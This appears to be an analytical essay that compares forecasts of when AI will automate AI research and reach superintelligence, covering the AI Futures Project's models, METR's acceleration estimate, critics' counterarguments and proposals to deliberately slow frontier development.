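Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster, but research only about 5 times faster, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try. They expected most of that gain to come from using the same chips better. They estimated a factor of 1.5 to 3 from concentrating chips on the most urgent project, 1.2 to 2 from running smaller experiments, another 1.2 to 2 from wasting fewer experiments, and 1.1 to 1.5 from designing them better. They also allowed for a small loss because copies of one AI share the same blind spots. Together these guesses give 5.8, which they lowered to 5.

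The same method gave a speed-up of 417 for the superhuman AI researcher. They thought this was too high and instead used surveys, which gave 24 and 26. That was probably wise, but it also casts doubt on the estimate of 5, as they acknowledge. One survey asked only six AI safety researchers how they would cope with a tenth of their computing power. Another asked only eight current or former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster a company would progress if all its staff were as good as its best. A third seems to be the five-person survey that Davidson and Houlden also used, so the two models are not fully independent.

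The figure of 19 years comes from a calculation about diminishing returns. Suppose an AI as good as a typical company researcher takes 10 years of research to build, and one as good as the best researcher takes another 5. Total research grows by a factor of 1.5 in that second step. Kokotajlo and Lifland define the next gap as twice as large, so research must grow by 1.5², or 2.25, from 15 years to about 34, which is 19 more years of work. If the second step took 10 years instead of 5, the same formula would give 60 years.

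Their 80% interval is 2.3 to 380 years for this step and 2.4 to a million years for the next. For the arrival of superintelligence, it is June 2027 to after 2100. They acknowledge that the forecast relies on intuition. It is best read as an explanation of how a one-year take-off could happen, because the data behind it are too limited to show that one is likely.

### How the dates changed

The starting date of March 2027 was also uncertain. The original model allowed each doubling of METR's time horizons to take less time than the last. This makes sense in principle, because an AI that could beat people at tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon. But the date then depends on how quickly the doubling time shrinks, which nobody can measure well. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 40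 months, whether it started at a minute or a day. If each takes only 5% less time, the horizon becomes infinite after 80 months.

AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* records that Lifland changed the model in May 2025 after feedback, which moved the dates somewhat later. The bigger change came in December, when the group replaced the model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that the old model predicted a superhuman coder in 2027 or 2028, while the new one predicted it in 2032. Most of the difference came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it fully automated coding, which in effect accepted part of the sceptics' argument about bottlenecks.

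The forecasts then moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median forecast for fully automated coding went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Time horizons were doubling faster than they had assumed, and coding agents had become much more useful.

Using several methods, Lifland and colleagues all forecast in November that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They count AI researchers as superhuman once a company would rather keep them and dismiss all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.

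| Method | Date for the superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Assume AI's research judgment keeps improving at its recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's contribution per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's index of its own automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Use only runs of the full model that match METR's estimate for November | February 2027 |

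The agreement is weaker than it seems because all five methods rely on evidence from Anthropic. If METR overestimated the acceleration or Anthropic's staff overestimated their productivity, several of the dates would be too early. The February date moves later when the model also has to match a smaller speed-up in May 2026.

### How 2026 compares with the scenario

*AI 2027* made enough specific predictions for its writers to grade them. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the events the scenario places in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. By July 2026 they had raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%.

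The average includes both accurate and inaccurate predictions. The scenario predicted that the best model would score 85% on a test of software repair by mid-2025, but it scored 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Time horizons kept pace with the original model but were well below the scenario's graph, because the graph contained an error.

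AI's contribution to software research was also behind schedule in February. By November, Lifland and colleagues judged it to be five months ahead of schedule, after METR's report led them to estimate that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. This contribution matters more to the forecast than revenue or benchmark scores because it drives the take-off. But their new estimate is based mainly on one heavily redacted assessment.

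### The current forecasts

Paul Christiano gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down, according to a summary by Dwarkesh Patel quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The AI Futures Project cites a combined forecast from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold that gave an even chance of human-level general AI by 2030. That forecast dates from December 2025, well before METR's report.

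| Forecaster | Milestone | Date or probability | Main reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Superintelligence | Within a year, on a simple extrapolation | Anthropic's acceleration feeds on itself |
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government | One in three within a year | Progress continues at full speed |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at nearly all intellectual tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 | Automated research in 2027, then rapid gains |
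| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | Just under 50% in 2027 | The acceleration is real, but the data are noisy |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | A company target |
| Patel | AI as good as the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years | AI research resembles the mathematics AI is good at |
| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 | Automated research packs years of progress into one |
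| Metaculus and Manifold | Human-level general AI | 50% by 2030 | Many forecasters combined |
| Erdil | AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 | Chips and data limit self-improvement |
| Erdil | Full automation of work | Median of 2040 | Other abilities and resources take longer |
| AI researchers surveyed in 2023 | Machines better than people at every task | 50% by 2047 | No shared reasoning |

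These forecasts are for different milestones, so some of them agree more than their dates suggest. For example, OpenAI's automated researcher could arrive on time and still be bad at law or medicine. Kokotajlo and Erdil also disagree less than people usually suggest. In Patel's debate, Kokotajlo put the chance of superhuman AI before 2029 at more than 50% and Erdil put it at 20%, but both agreed that even 20% is high enough to need a serious plan.

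Cotra's date is an extrapolation that assumes the recent acceleration compounds. For that to happen, extra labour must make up for scarce experiments, and each gain must make researchers faster again. The extrapolation also treats superintelligence as a continuation of the same progress, so AI's abilities must carry over to other fields. Anyone who doubts one of these assumptions has reason to expect a later date.

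Patel gives the same answers but expects more delay. His comparison with mathematics makes him doubt that a shortage of good ideas will hold AI back. He allows up to a couple of years between his two dates for the gains from automated research to reach every field, although he thinks it could all happen in 2027. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away.

Erdil mainly doubts that AI progress will compound. He puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion in the next three years at 10% to 20%. His median date for full automation is much later because, without such an explosion, AI would first need more chips and experience in other kinds of work. He still expects fast progress in the meantime, including AI that can beat any video game on Steam by the end of 2027.

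### The case against 2027

*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that people have read too much into METR's report. The report is about AI research at Anthropic, so it gives no evidence on whether automating that research would produce AI systems that are expert in other fields. Many people who expect superintelligence later have always doubted that step. The objection barely weakens a forecast that AI research will be automated in 2027, but it is a good reason not to move the date for superintelligence forward by as much as the date for automated AI research.

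Tadepalli also considers what it would mean if AI made Anthropic's researchers seven times as fast. Under Greenblatt's rule, research would go 7^0.55, or about 2.9, times as fast. Losing 91% of the computing power for experiments would slow research by about the same factor, so the company should prefer that loss to giving up its best models. Tadepalli calculates that it should also prefer to fire 98% of its researchers. He suspects that its staff would reject both trades.

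OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question. They estimated that the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its headcount, to use the best current AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies an uplift of about 1.3, which would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

That probably underestimates AI's total effect, because GPT-5.2 already helped somewhat and the question measures only what newer models added. OpenAI's researchers may also benefit less than Anthropic's. But respondents had to weigh AI against something they value, so I trust their answers more than those from an emoji poll about how many times faster they feel.

 

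Google DeepMind's recovery is further evidence against a large effect. Its public models were competitive again by November, after being far behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic six months earlier. Tadepalli argues that if better internal models gave a company a decisive lead in research, DeepMind should have fallen further behind. But DeepMind may still have weaker internal models, and it has other advantages, such as its stock of chips. Its recovery is therefore stronger evidence against one company pulling far ahead than against AI progress speeding up everywhere.

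### Fast take-off, slow take-off or a plateau

Small differences in how strongly the gains compound lead to very different take-offs. The next table shows how long ten normal years of progress would take, depending on how each year's worth of progress changes the pace. It starts from the estimate that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast, so a normal year's worth takes about seven months.

| Effect of each year's worth of progress | Time for ten years' worth |
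|---|---|
| The pace doubles | 1.2 years |
| The pace rises by 20% | 3.0 years |
| The pace stays the same | 5.9 years |
| The pace falls by 10% | 9.9 years |

The first row is a fast take-off, like the one in *AI 2027*. The second is slower but still extraordinary. In the last row, the gains run out and the decade of progress takes about as long as it would have without acceleration. All four cases are identical for the first seven months, so a forecaster who sees only the current pace can't tell which one has begun.

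In the AI Futures Project's model, what happens after AI automates coding depends mainly on AI's research judgment. If that judgment improves faster than good ideas become scarce, the gains compound. If it doesn't, the acceleration fades, and reaching superintelligence takes more computing power.

In December 2025 Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow fully automated coding within a year, and a 60% chance that it would within three. His estimates were higher than the model's because the model left out automated chip design, robots and the wider economy, which could keep progress going after software gains slowed. Kokotajlo's median estimate for the length of this take-off was about one year and Lifland's was about two, mostly because Kokotajlo expects AI's research judgment to improve faster.

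AI could keep improving even after a plateau. Naam expects AI to keep helping with its own development without a runaway loop, and companies could still add chips and collect data. Progress would then depend on how much they could afford to spend.

### How well forecasters have done

Forecasters have mostly underestimated recent AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions about the previous 18 months. Many came from LEAP, a Forecasting Research Institute panel that includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events).

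| Question | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, more optimistic than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% reliability by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
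| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public made the least accurate forecasts. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that what leaders expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. If the same rule held over longer periods, OpenAI would have an automated researcher between March 2028 and early 2031, based on the target it repeated in September 2026. OpenAI reached its research intern goal on time, by its own definition.

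Todd gives two reasons for his errors. He expected the faster progress that began in 2024 to slow partway back to the older trend, but it didn't. He also misread low benchmark scores. On a steady trend, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a model with a low score can be only a few steps from solving the test.

This record is a good reason to distrust forecasts that assume AI is about to slow down. It is weaker evidence that superintelligence will arrive in 2027, because most of the questions are about benchmarks and revenue. Forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. They have also been too optimistic about some benchmarks. In a survey that Lifland and Kokotajlo cite, respondents expected a top score of 88% on the software repair test by the end of 2025, but the actual top score was 81%.

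Longer forecasts are harder to judge because most of their dates haven't passed. The AI Futures Project describes several that compared computing power with the human brain. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, predicted it for the late 2020s. Cotra's 2020 report gave a median of 2050. The AI Futures Project thinks this method has a surprisingly good record compared with other forecasts of its time. However, Moravec's first date was wrong, and it is too early to judge the others.

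Forecasts have also changed quickly, which is another reason for caution. In April 2026, Lifland's median for automated coding was mid-2030. By November, he thought AI would probably take over all of AI research in 2027. New evidence can justify a change that large, but a careful forecaster who moves his date about three years earlier because of one report could move it back because of another.

### Slowing down on purpose

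Most of the early dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Lifland and colleagues state this assumption, but they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher behave as intended.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, also calls on AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He previously argued that a careful company could compete at the frontier and push its rivals towards safety. He now thinks this isn't enough, partly because AI has been advancing so fast since about the summer of 2026. Leaders of other large AI companies supported the call, according to Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*.

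Pacing would delay superintelligence without ruling it out, and Amodei expects that progress "will still seem fast". A voluntary slowdown is hard to keep up when each company fears that the others will break it. METR's data through the end of October show no sign that Anthropic had slowed down. Christiano wants to go further and pause improvements to frontier AI's algorithms until security and alignment are ready. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, which fits his later dates.

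Proposals to ban recursive self-improvement by law would take the decision away from the companies. Such a law would have to define the term precisely. A definition that covered any use of AI to improve AI would forbid the coding tools developers now use. If the law covered only systems that build their successors without people, a company could comply by having one person approve each step. Inspectors would also have to detect research inside a company's own data centres. Limits on computing power, such as the cap Larsen and Dean propose, are easier to check.

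A slowdown would also make the forecasts harder to score. If companies hold back and 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, it will be hard to tell whether forecasters who expected one would have been right had companies kept going at full speed.
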